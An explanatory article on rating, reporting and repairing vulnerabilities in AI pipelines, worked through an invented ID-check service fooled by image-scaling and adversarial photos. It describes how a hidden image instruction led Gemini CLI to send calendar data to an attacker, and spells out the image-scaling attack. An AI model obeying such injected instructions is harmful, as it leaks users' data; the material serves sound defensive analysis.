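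CVSS also works well for many security findings in AI products. Most of the AI-related CVE records in Maugeri's count were traditional software vulnerabilities, like the flaws in Pillow and llama.cpp. Even some attacks through a model are easy to score. Trail of Bits hid an instruction in an image and made Gemini CLI send calendar data to an attacker. The attack required a user to open a malicious file on their own computer, so CVSS 3.1 classes it as a local attack that requires user interaction.

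The harm was a loss of confidentiality in a service outside the command-line program. A changed scope and a high impact on confidentiality give an impact subscore of 3.993. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835, so the score is 1.08 × (3.993 + 1.835) = 6.294, which rounds up to 6.3. The metrics describe what happened. Someone could argue that exposing one person's calendar is only a low impact, but that argument would be about the facts of the case.

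### Which failures belong to CVSS

The extreme scores of 0.0 and 10.0 result mostly from how CVSS was used. The resizer's 0.0 is correct for a resizer and misleads only a manager who applies it to the whole pipeline. The 10.0 for gradient descent combines the method's worst consequences across every product that might use it, but no operator runs gradient descent as a product. The same exercise would give an extreme score to almost any general-purpose method that somebody uses in a car, though Spring and colleagues blamed CVSS for the result.

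An analyst can avoid both extremes by scoring the smallest system whose policy the attacker breaks. For the hidden picture, that is the ID-check service, because neither the resizer nor the classifier has a policy about who gets an account. The remaining difference, between 7.5 and 8.6, comes from the scope metric. This was a fault in version 3.1, and version 4.0 largely fixes it by recording harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems.

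The other problems come from CVSS itself, wherever the analyst draws the boundary. It has no way to record that an attack works one time in 25, or that the next version of the model may behave differently. The threat metrics can change over time, but they cover only whether exploit code exists and whether attackers are using it, so an unreliable attack and a reliable one would get the same values if both were public. CVSS also treats wrong decisions coarsely by design. The Safety metric helps when people could get hurt, but it doesn't capture the harm to a bank with a thousand false customers.

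These faults matter less for the hidden picture than for the altered photo. The hidden picture works every time, survives retraining and has a definite result, so a CVSS vector describes it fairly well. For the altered photo, the investigator should supplement the vector with the measured success rate, the number of attempts the service allows and the classifier's version. In both cases, the report should say which system the score covers, because "5.3" or "8.6" alone could refer to either the classifier or the service that acts on its output.

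## Ranking the problem by other methods

A score of 8.6 gives the ID-check company's managers good reason to think the hidden picture could do serious harm. They still have to decide whether to stop automatic approvals today, replace the resizer in the next release, or leave the problem unfixed. If 2,000 people apply each day and an employee needs two minutes to check a card, checking every card by hand would take about 67 staff hours a day. That is worth paying for if impostors are already using the trick, but probably wasteful if nobody is using it and an engineer can replace the resizer within a week.

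The right choice depends on facts about this deployment that a base score leaves out. Similarly, according to the CVE Program, participants at the July 2026 forum said of vulnerabilities in general that more reports don't automatically mean more risk, and that exploitability, exposure and an organisation's own circumstances matter more as the number of reports grows.

### AIVSS, a score built for agents

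OWASP publishes the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do. The project reasons that an ordinary flaw does more damage in an agent that can plan, use tools and act alone than in a passive program. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to the project's leader (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

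The analyst rates ten characteristics of the system as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full) and adds up the ratings. The increase is a share of the gap between the base score and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the vulnerability is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

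For the ID-check pipeline, reasonable ratings would be:

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | The code approves real customers without a person |
| External tools | 0.5 | It can write approvals but nothing else |
| Natural-language control | 0 | The input is a photo |
| Use of context | 0 | The classifier sees only the submitted picture |
| Non-determinism | 0 | The same photo always gets the same score |
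| Opacity | 0.5 | The company keeps the photo and score but deletes the small picture |
| Memory across sessions | 0 | Earlier applications don't affect later ones |
| Changing identity | 0 | The service always runs with the same permissions |
| Interaction with other agents | 0 | There are none |
| Self-modification | 0 | The code and settings stay fixed |

The factors add up to 2.0. The service's CVSS 4.0 vector, with high harm to integrity in both the ID check and the account system, belongs to a group with a table value of 9.3. CVSS then adjusts for the vector's position within the group, which gives a base score of 9.2. With a working exploit and no protection, the calculation is

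Uplift = (10 − 9.2) × 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.155

AIVSS = (9.2 + 0.155) × 1.00 = 9.355, or 9.4.

The ten ratings have almost no effect here. Rating every factor as 1 would raise the score only to 10.0, and OWASP advises treating scores within the same severity band as equivalent. The ratings matter slightly more if the analyst counts the accounts as part of the service, which lowers the base score to 8.7. The AIVSS score is then 9.0 (critical), but a small disagreement about record-keeping could lead an analyst to rate opacity as 0, which would lower the score to 8.9 (high).

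The ratings also don't reflect the cause of the vulnerability. An identical pipeline with a safe resizer would get the same ten ratings, because no factor measures whether two components receive the same picture. AIVSS suits the Trail of Bits attack on Gemini CLI better. That assistant called tools without asking the user, so it would rate highly on autonomy, and requiring approval for each call would lower that rating. OWASP recommends this kind of fix when most of a score comes from the uplift.

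In its most extreme example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, so the final score is 7.1. Limiting the assistant's memory would help more than patching a particular flaw.

AIVSS handles composition mainly through CVSS 4.0's separate metrics for subsequent systems. In one OWASP example that comes close to a composed vulnerability, a customer-service agent passes on a crafted message that makes other agents fail. OWASP locates the harm in the later agents because the first one "just passes the message", but the example's vector also gives the first agent a high loss of availability. Even the designers, then, did not consistently apply the boundary between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems.

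The evidence for the numbers is thin. All ten factors have equal weight, which would be unlikely if someone had measured their effects. OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong protection a provisional value from design consensus, and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their protections work. That value also conflicts with the description of the CVSS score as a risk floor, because strong protection lowers the ID check's score from 9.355 to 6.3, well below its base score of 9.2.

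In December 2025, the project asked contributors to rank ten agent risks by severity. They put the manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three, but the worked example for that risk has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom, but their example scored 9.4. These differences don't support the formula, but they don't refute it either, because each example covers only one scenario. OWASP calls the contributors an "external validation signal", but they weren't really external because they had already contributed to the project.

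AIVSS may also make prioritizing harder. Three of the ten worked examples have critical base scores, while seven have critical AIVSS scores and the remaining three have high ones. A team with a long list of agent vulnerabilities could end up with nearly all of them at the top. OWASP is working on a companion method that uses SSVC, an existing approach, to turn severity bands into decisions about how to respond.

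### SSVC, a decision instead of a score

Spring and others proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to ranking vulnerabilities by CVSS. The analyst answers a few questions, and a decision tree maps the answers to an action. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that the result describes the risk to one stakeholder, such as the supplier who writes a patch or the deployer who installs it. A report from the Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, defines separate decision points for coordinators.

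The company runs the ID check, so it is a deployer. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* lists four decision points for deployers:

- **Exploitation** is whether attackers are using the vulnerability. Researchers have published ways to make image-scaling attacks, and the investigator's test worked, but the company doesn't know of any impostor who has used one. The answer is "proof of concept".
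- **System exposure** is how easily attackers can reach the system. Anybody on the internet can use the upload form, so exposure is open.
- **Utility** is how much an attacker gains for the effort. It combines whether the attack is automatable with "value density", which is how much one success yields. A script could prepare and submit the photos, but each success yields only one account. In the table in *Compound Decision Points*, an automatable attack with diffuse value is "efficient".
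- **Human impact** covers safety and the organisation's mission. No one gets hurt, but the company relies on the check to keep impostors out, so it could reasonably answer "high".

The usual outcomes for a deployer are to defer the repair, include it in scheduled maintenance, make it sooner than scheduled, or drop other work and make it immediately. CERT/CC encourages organisations to define their own decision points and timeframes. For systems with open exposure and efficient utility, the company could adopt these rules:

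| Exploitation | Low human impact | High human impact |
|---|---|---|
| None known | Defer | Scheduled |
| Proof of concept | Scheduled | Sooner than scheduled |
| Active | Sooner than scheduled | Immediate |

Under these rules, the company should replace the resizer this week without waiting for the next release, but it can keep approving customers automatically in the meantime. If it finds an impostor who used the trick, exploitation becomes "active", and it should stop automatic approvals the same day. The photography club could wait for its next scheduled update because only a website badge is at stake.

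Unlike CVSS, SSVC doesn't require the analyst to treat damage to a bank account and damage to a website badge as the same kind of integrity loss. A manager who disagrees with the decision can also point to the answer that seems wrong. The main disadvantage is that the decision depends heavily on a few coarse judgements. If the company had rated human impact as low, the repair could have waited for the next release. CERT/CC's questions alone aren't enough to determine which rating is right.

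SSVC also doesn't indicate whether a repair exists. The altered photo that fools the classifier has no known dependable fix, but it could get the same four answers as the hidden picture. The company would have to read "sooner than scheduled" as a deadline for a mitigation, such as limiting attempts. Like CVSS, SSVC has no input for the attack's success rate.

CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes a different decision tree with five inputs: exploitation, technical impact, whether the attack is automatable, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system, and the effect on public well-being. The outcomes are Track, Track\*, Attend and Act. A vulnerability rated Act needs the involvement of the organisation's leaders, and CISA recommends fixing it as soon as possible. CISA describes the tree as a tool for US governments at all levels and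 operators of critical infrastructure (CISA).

CISA answers the first three questions for the CVE records it assesses, and the NVD passes them on to users. According to *SSVC.pm* (2026), which describes a program for working with SSVC, the other two require local judgement by design. The ID-check company has no CVE record, so it has to answer all five. The three general answers add little work because they are the easiest to get from its own test. SSVC data may become more common in public records, since the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) list SSVC integration among the main topics of that October's workshop.

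### Exploitation data that depends on a CVE ID

Two other popular tools help show whether attackers are using a vulnerability. FIRST publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

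Both organise their data by CVE ID. For example, a SANS vulnerability bulletin identifies a WordPress flaw as CVE-2026-63030 and notes that it has been on CISA's list since 21 July 2026. The flaw is an interpretation conflict, the same general type of weakness as the hidden picture. But the ID-check pipeline is private and has no CVE ID, so neither tool could include it even if impostors were opening accounts every day.

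The hidden picture has no EPSS entry. If a team sorts its vulnerabilities by EPSS probability and the spreadsheet treats a blank as zero, the hidden picture will end up at the bottom, as if exploitation were unlikely. The team should enter the probability as "unknown" and rank the vulnerability another way.

If a supplier sold the ID check as a package and the hidden-picture flaw got a CVE ID, EPSS could estimate the probability of exploitation. The estimate might still be poor, because EPSS learns from records of attacks that security products have detected, and most of those products treat an altered photo of a card as an ordinary upload. Victims would more likely discover the attack through a fraud investigation, and they might never connect it to the resizer.

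The company has better evidence in its own archive of full-size photos and their scores. It can run the investigator's averaging test on every past application to see whether somebody has already used the trick on this service. The result would also determine the value for exploitation in SSVC.

### Attack–defence trees for whole systems

SSVC can help the company decide how quickly to act, but it doesn't compare possible repairs. Attack–defence trees, such as the three Nagaraja and Bahsi drew for their healthcare assistant, are better for that because the analyst attaches each defence to the attack steps it makes harder.

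The researchers started with a diagram of the assistant's components and data flows, and listed the threats at each point where data crosses from one security zone to another. They then divided each attack into preconditions, which give the attacker access, and an execution step that uses that access. To inject a prompt, for instance, an attacker could first steal a user's login, infect the user's computer or intercept traffic, though a malicious user already has the access needed.

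The researchers took each step's CVSS 3.1 exploitability from a comparable published vulnerability. If several fitted, they used the easiest to exploit. If none did, they adapted the values for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction from a loosely similar case and recorded why.

Defences change these answers. Requiring a second login factor can raise the privileges an attacker needs, isolating a component can raise the complexity, and having a person review each action adds user interaction. For each path, the researchers compared four strategies, which were to protect only the most important preconditions, all the preconditions, the execution step, or both the preconditions and the execution step. They gave every control a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience to users. A list of permitted tool calls is usually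 rated 1 or 2, while encrypting and authenticating all traffic between components is rated 3.

The method is easy to apply to the ID check, where the attacker wants an account in a false name and can use either the hidden picture or the altered photo. The CVSS calculations gave exploitabilities of 3.89 for the hidden picture and 2.22 for the altered photo at high complexity. The tree's score is based on the easier path, the hidden picture, so without treatment the service keeps its base score of 7.5 for an unchanged scope.

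| Treatment | Hidden picture | Altered photo | Easier path | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 2.22 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Resizer that averages pixels | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Person reviews every card | 2.84 | 1.62 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Replacing the resizer lowers the score more than human review does, and it costs less. One engineer could probably make and test the change, which would be level 1 or 2, while reviewing 2,000 cards a day would be level 3 or 4. The table also shows that the altered photo is still possible after the company replaces the resizer, so a manager wouldn't think that one repair had fixed both problems.

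The exact values are less reliable. An averaging resizer stops the hidden picture almost completely, but CVSS can only raise the attack's complexity from low to high, as if a skilled impostor could still succeed. CVSS also gives human review the same value whichever picture the reviewer sees, because it records only that a person took part. A reviewer looking at the full-size photo could spot the forgery, while one looking at the small picture would see a genuine card and approve it. The analyst has to notice that difference.

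Logs and audits don't change the score in this method, because they don't make a successful attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that such measures reduce risk by helping defenders respond faster, and discuss them separately. If the company kept the small pictures and showed them to its auditors, it would catch more impostors, but the tree's score would still be 7.5.

One of the rules can also make a system look safer than it is. The researchers assume that the execution step is hard if at least half of the preconditions are hard. In their example, an attacker can get in by either of two easy routes, and the defender protects one. The execution step's exploitability then falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the unprotected route. The researchers call treating ties as hard conservative, but it lowers the score, because harder attacks score lower. An analyst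 could avoid this by scoring each route separately and keeping the highest score.

The study is a single worked case, and its scores inherit the weaknesses of CVSS, but the trees represent composition better than AIVSS or SSVC does. An "and" node can show that the impostor needs both a mismatch between the pictures and automatic approval, so removing either breaks the path. In the healthcare study, the same threats also appeared under several of the attacker's goals, which helped the researchers find places where one defence would block many paths.

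Public records have no comparable structure. At the July 2026 forum, Abbasi called for CVE records that better represent how vulnerabilities combine, which a tree shows and a single base score leaves out. Better records would help companies that buy the packaged ID check, but they wouldn't help the owner of the private pipeline, who has to draw the tree independently.

### Composite scores for AI risk

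*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines many kinds of information in one score. It sorts more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. An analyst estimates a vulnerability's likelihood and impact, and the formula gives extra weight to severe outcomes. The method also adjusts the score for context, regulation, technical exposure, deployment and the risk that remains after protective measures. Finally, a simulation varies the inputs to show how much the score could change.

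A range of scores suits the altered photo, whose success rate is uncertain. But the simulation can produce that range only from the analyst's own estimates, so running it thousands of times won't reveal how often the attack works if nobody knows. The incidents support the choice of categories more than they support the weights. Users can adjust the weights, so two companies could give the same pipeline different scores without either making a mistake.

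CORTEX also combines security and compliance in one score. The ID check's score could rise because of how a regulator classifies identity checks, even though the impostor's attack would be no easier. A combined score may help a board compare all of a company's AI risks, but an engineer would have to examine its components to find out what to repair.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a narrower rating for jailbreaks. It grades them by how much capability an attacker gains, how broadly they work and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). This could help a chatbot's developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. The rating doesn't fit the ID check, because the impostor gains only a false approval from the classifier, not a capability.

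The most useful combination for the hidden picture is SSVC to set the deadline and a tree to choose the repair. Neither requires a CVE ID.

| Method | Inputs | Output | CVE ID needed? | Handling of composition | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | CVSS 4.0 score, ten agent factors, exploit status, protections | Score from 0 to 10 | No | Mostly through CVSS's subsequent-system metrics | Expert consensus and a contributor survey that doesn't match the example scores |
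| SSVC | Exploitation, exposure, utility, human impact | A decision about when to act | No | Considers harm in the whole deployment, but doesn't show how parts combine | Expert judgement, with rules each organisation can change |
| EPSS | CVE record and data on past attacks | Probability of exploitation in 30 days | Yes | None beyond what the record describes | Forecasts can be compared with later detected attacks |
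| CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities list | Evidence of real attacks | Listed or not listed | Yes | None beyond what the record describes | Strong for listed entries, but absence proves little |
| Attack–defence trees | System diagram, CVSS 3.1 values, possible defences and costs | Attack paths and a comparison of repairs | No, but values come from similar CVEs | Explicit, through "and" and "or" nodes | One healthcare case study |
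| CORTEX | Likelihood, impact and five kinds of adjustment | Composite score with a range | No | Only as part of the analyst's estimates | Incident data for the categories, adjustable weights |

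## Reporting the problem and checking the fix

The investigator knows the cause and has a preferred repair, but somebody else has to make it. If the investigator reports only that the classifier approved a forged card, the company will probably send the report to the wrong team.

### What the report has to show

People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one wrong answer proves little. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report of one missed message is of little use to the supplier, and even reports of thousands may lead only to a small update of the training data. A report is valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter.

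By its own specification, the ID-check classifier may pass 1 in 1,000 forged cards. The investigator has to show that the impostor's approval wasn't one of these. If three different forgeries all get through, chance is a poor explanation, since the probability would be about 0.001³, or one in a billion. A usable report of a composed vulnerability therefore needs a success rate, along with four things that an ordinary bug report can often leave out:

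- **Versions and settings of every component.** The same library can be safe with one resizing method and unsafe with another.
- **The data flow**, including each copy of the input that goes to storage or to a person.
- **The policy that the result violates.** Without it, each supplier can reply that its component works as documented.
- **The success rate over a stated number of trials**, and the number of attempts that the service allows.
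- **A change that breaks the chain.** If the attack stops when the tester changes one thing and leaves everything else alone, the engineers know where to work.

Cattell and Ghosh point out that users of a hosted model usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the supplier repairs it. So the reporter should save every input and response with the time of the trial.

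### A report for the ID-check pipeline

The version numbers and test results in this example are invented, like the pipeline itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A customer can get a forged card approved by hiding a picture of a genuine card in the uploaded photo |
| Components | Pillow 12.2.0 (decoder and resizer), card classifier 3.1, approval code 2.4 |
| Settings | Uploads of 1024×1024 pixels, nearest-neighbour resizing to 256×256, approval above 0.9 |
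| Data flow | The decoded photo goes to storage and the auditors. A copy goes through the resizer to the classifier, and the program then deletes the small picture |
| Policy violated | The company may approve a customer automatically only if the classifier scored the card in the stored photo above 0.9 |
| Attack | In each 4×4 block, replace the pixel that the resizer copies with a pixel from a genuine card |
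| Trials | 60 specimen forgeries. Unaltered: 0 of 60 approved. With a hidden picture: 60 of 60 approved |
| Change that breaks the chain | With a resizer that averages each block, and no other change: 0 of 60 approved |
| Change that doesn't help | Retraining the classifier, which correctly scored the picture it received |
| Weakness types | CWE-436, leading to CWE-1039 |
| Severity | CVSS 3.1 score of 8.6 for the whole service, with accounts in a separate system |
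| Related problem | Small changes to a photo can make the classifier misjudge the forgery itself. This needs its own report and repair |
| Attachments | The photos, the small pictures, the script that made them and the approval log |

If the specimens are representative, 60 successes in 60 trials give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 95%. The unaltered forgeries show that the hidden picture caused the approvals. The third run shows that the attack depends on the resizer.

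### How this compares with the proposed minimum elements

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* proposes 15 fields for an AI vulnerability record. Several match the example, such as the weakness type, root cause, severity, affected products and mitigation. Others are administrative and worth adding, including the reporter's name, the date and the current status.

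None of the 15 fields is specifically for the data flow, the violated policy or the number of trials. The model details field covers a model's type and version, so the resizer would have to go under the root cause or in the free-text description. The proposal does list dependencies between components as an unsolved challenge.

Its worked example is a membership inference attack, in which someone queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. The entry usefully states what access the attacker needs and suggests three mitigations, such as returning only the most probable classes. But it gives no success rate for the attack, so an engineer who made that change would have no baseline to compare with a retest result. It also gives a severity of 9.0, although the proposal elsewhere calls for more research before anyone can score such problems reliably.

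The proposed weakness list, AI-CWE, has four classes: poor validation of samples, poor filtering of data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead, and missing privacy safeguards. The hidden picture fits the filtering class best. That class's sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", recommends reconstructing the input, which can defend against image-scaling attacks. But the entry doesn't mention two parts of a system receiving different pictures, so CWE-436 is still the better label.

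The proposal's AI inventory can describe more of a pipeline because it includes configurations, dependencies, preprocessing, input formats and intended uses. It still centres on a model and the data behind it, and has no obvious place for the copy of the photo that auditors see. The investigator should attach the data-flow drawing whichever format the recipient uses.

### Where to send a report without a CVE ID

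Problems in a private pipeline should be reported to the operator first, because only the operator can repair it. An outsider should look for a disclosure policy before testing anything, since some policies offer partial protection from prosecution. Uploading a forged card to the live service could open a real account, so asking for a test copy of the service is much safer.

Suppliers may also need to know about the problem. The resizer's supplier could warn users in its manual about nearest-neighbour sampling, and the classifier's supplier could state which resizing method it expects. A supplier that sells the whole pipeline should receive the full report.

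Many AI vendors have no channel for receiving vulnerability reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They found that 64% had a disclosure channel and only 18% (48 vendors) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They classed 46 vendors as proactive because these vendors clarified which AI reports they accept, and 115 as silent on the subject. The other 103 rejected AI reports or had no channel.

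Among policies that did address AI, coverage varied widely by type of problem. Piao and colleagues report that adversarial examples were in scope in 80% of cases and prompt injection in 71%, but jailbreaking in only 27% and hallucination in 17%. Problems described as violations of security goals were in scope most often, at 91%. A reporter should therefore begin with "an outsider can open an account in a false name" and then explain the altered image. These percentages come from at most 48 vendors, and the study didn't cover ordinary image libraries or companies that only use AI products.

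**CERT/CC** can publish a vulnerability note under its own number. Cattell and Ghosh mention a case in which researchers had learned to evade Cylance's malware detector, and which received a note but no CVE ID. CERT/CC still publishes these notes, and its *Vulnerability Notes Database* has one from 16 September 2026 about Sentry Seer, an AI debugging tool that could execute an attacker's input in a privileged environment. A note would suit a resizing mistake that several suppliers had made, because it could explain the shared design once, but it would do little for a single private pipeline.

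The **AI Vulnerability Database** (AVID) is an open catalogue of failures in AI systems. *Establishing Minimum Elements* proposes a separate database with a similar name, AIVD, which would assign its own "AI-CVE" numbers. Before relying on AVID, a reporter should check the dates of its newest entries and ask whether someone will review the submission. An entry can help other developers recognise the problem, but it doesn't oblige the operator to act.

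These routes don't settle disagreements about whether a flaw exists. A supplier can reject a valid report by saying its model operates within its normal error rate, and outsiders may be unable to check that claim. For such cases, Cattell and Ghosh propose a separate disclosure process in which an adjudicator would judge the model against its documented purpose.

### Replacing the resizer

Area scaling replaces each block of pixels with its average, so all 16 pixels of a block in the ID-check pipeline would count equally. If a block has a brightness of 200 and the impostor wants the classifier to receive 40, she would have to turn about 13 of the 16 pixels black, whereas with nearest-neighbour sampling she had to change only one.

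Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against attackers who knew about it. One attack spread small changes over each block, and another changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the attacker's target image after shrinking, but the target was partly visible in every full-size image, and most images needed changes to around half of their pixels.

The researchers then let the attacker choose a source image that already resembled the target. The attack images became more similar to their sources, but the target was still visible in all of the 100 best pairs. A forged ID card resembles a genuine one, so the company should repeat this experiment with cards, where a visible difference might be as small as one digit in a date.

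If a company can't change its resizer, it can clean the photo before resizing it. Quiring and colleagues identified the pixels that a resizer would read and replaced each one with the median of the neighbouring pixels that it would not read. This stopped every ordinary image-scaling attack in their tests and restored the classifier's original answer for at least 99.6% of the attack images. A faster version, which uses a random neighbour instead of the median, restored 88% to 98%, depending on the library and scaling method.

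Gao and colleagues found that the median filter, which had looked like the better choice, only partly protects against their combined attack on the resizer and the model. An attacker must change many pixels to move a median far, but a small adversarial change requires moving it only slightly. With 20,000 queries and the same limit on visible change, the combined attack succeeded on 90% of images without a filter and 67% with the median filter, compared with 53% for an attack on the model alone.

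The random filter was the only one of the five defences that Gao and colleagues couldn't exploit. It gives every pixel in the window the same influence on average, so an attacker has no favoured pixels in which to hide a change. Area scaling has the same property by design and doesn't add random noise to honest customers' photos, so it is the best first repair for the ID check.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the upload size and not shrinking images, instead of searching for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. This removes the mismatch, but a card photographed at 256×256 pixels may be too small for an auditor to read.

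### Other places to break the chain

Showing people what the model receives requires little storage. A 256×256 colour picture takes about 197 kilobytes without compression, so 2,000 applications a day would need less than 400 megabytes. Auditors should see the full-size and small versions side by side, because the small one alone would hide the forgery. This check comes too late to prevent the approval and covers only the photos that auditors happen to open.

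**Hardening the classifier** could help only with the altered photo.

**Limiting what the decision rule may approve** protects against both attacks and perhaps against ones nobody has found yet. For instance, the company could approve basic accounts automatically but require a person to check the card before raising a customer's payment limit. If a tenth of 2,000 daily applicants wanted a higher limit, two-minute checks would take under seven staff hours instead of the 67 needed to check everyone. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that text in an image shouldn't be able to make an agent start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation.

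An impostor could still openly upload a photo of somebody else's genuine card. That wouldn't break the company's policy, because the classifier would have scored the card in the stored photo. The company needs a different check that the card belongs to the applicant.

The ID-check company should replace the resizer, keep both pictures and limit automatic approvals. Replacing the resizer removes the known cause, and the other two changes reduce the damage if the repair is incomplete.

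### MITRE's suggested mitigations

Most of the mitigations MITRE lists for CWE-1039 concern the model, so they are more relevant to the altered photo than to the hidden picture.

| Suggestion | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data | Worth testing, but it protects best against the kinds of change used in training |
| Pruning or compressing the model | MITRE mentions resilience to altered data, but none of the page's five references is a study of pruning |
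| Making the model less sensitive to small changes | ID-check customers supply the whole file and needn't keep their changes small |
| Using several models | The result depends on the rule that combines them, and averaging two scores let a good forgery through |
| Sending uncertain cases to a person | The hidden picture gets a confident 0.97, so it may not look unusual |
| Cleaning or transforming the input | Gao and colleagues exploited the median filter but not the random filter |
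| Defensive distillation | Overtaken by stronger attacks in 2017 |
| Giving less detailed output | This slows some attacks, but Gao and colleagues needed only the final label |

Defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model produces, to try to make its answers less sensitive to small changes in the input. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), with attacks that succeeded on both distilled and ordinary models. MITRE revised the mitigations on its page in April 2025 but still recommends the technique. It also describes distillation as a step applied before the input reaches the model, although distillation is a way of training a model.

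### Whether combined defences keep their effect

A company that adopts several defences can't assume that each will work as well as it does alone. *Landseer* (Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models with different combinations of defences and measures the results. It compares each combination with the same combination minus one defence. A change of more than 2% in accuracy or in a defence's own measure counts as interference.

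The team started with 35 published defences. Eleven had no public code, and another six had code with bugs that the team couldn't repair. The team ended up using 11 defences in more than 700 combinations. Of 15 pairings that earlier researchers had also considered, eight conflicted. For example, adversarial training conflicted with a watermark that owners put into a model to prove it is theirs.

The stage at which a defence acts can change the result. Removing suspicious examples before adversarial training improved both defences, whereas a method that cleaned the model after adversarial training conflicted with it. When some third defences were also in use, the watermark survived better if the developers removed suspicious examples before adding the watermark rather than after.

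Sharma and colleagues used one small image dataset, CIFAR-10, and one model design, ResNet-20, so the conflicts they found may not occur in the ID check. They also assumed that combining threats creates no new kind of attack beyond those the individual defences cover. Gao and colleagues' combined attack gives good reason to doubt this. *Landseer* is useful for finding defences that weaken each other, but a company still needs to attack the finished pipeline.

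### Retesting the whole pipeline

The first retest should repeat the original attack through the real upload form. The tester should then assume the impostor knows about the repair. For the ID check, that means trying to influence the averages, combining an attack on the resizer with one on the classifier, and attacking the classifier alone. The last attack may still work even if the others fail, in which case the company has fixed the hidden-picture flaw but should keep the report on the altered photo open.

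The test for a wrong approval also has to change. The investigator originally detected the hidden picture by shrinking the stored photo with an averaging resizer and comparing the scores. Once the pipeline uses the same resizer, that test compares the pipeline with itself and will always pass. A person should instead look at the stored photos from approved trials and decide whether each shows the card that the classifier scored.

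Suppose none of 300 trials succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the success rate, *p*, is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide three by the number of trials.

The bound applies only to that attack, with inputs like those in the test. The trials also have to be independent, so submitting one photo 300 times to a pipeline that always gives the same answer counts as one trial. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if the service allows many attempts.

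The tester should check that honest customers still get through. Averaging can blur small print, and the classifier may have been trained on images from the old resizer. The company therefore has to measure the error rates for genuine cards and forgeries again before it relies on the threshold of 0.9.

Any later change to a component, such as a new library version, upload size, classifier or threshold, calls for another retest. The test script should read the current settings and make new attack photos for each release, because the old photos can miss a vulnerability that has returned. For example, a photo made for 4×4 blocks will probably fail if the company starts accepting 2048×2048 uploads, even if somebody has accidentally restored nearest-neighbour sampling.
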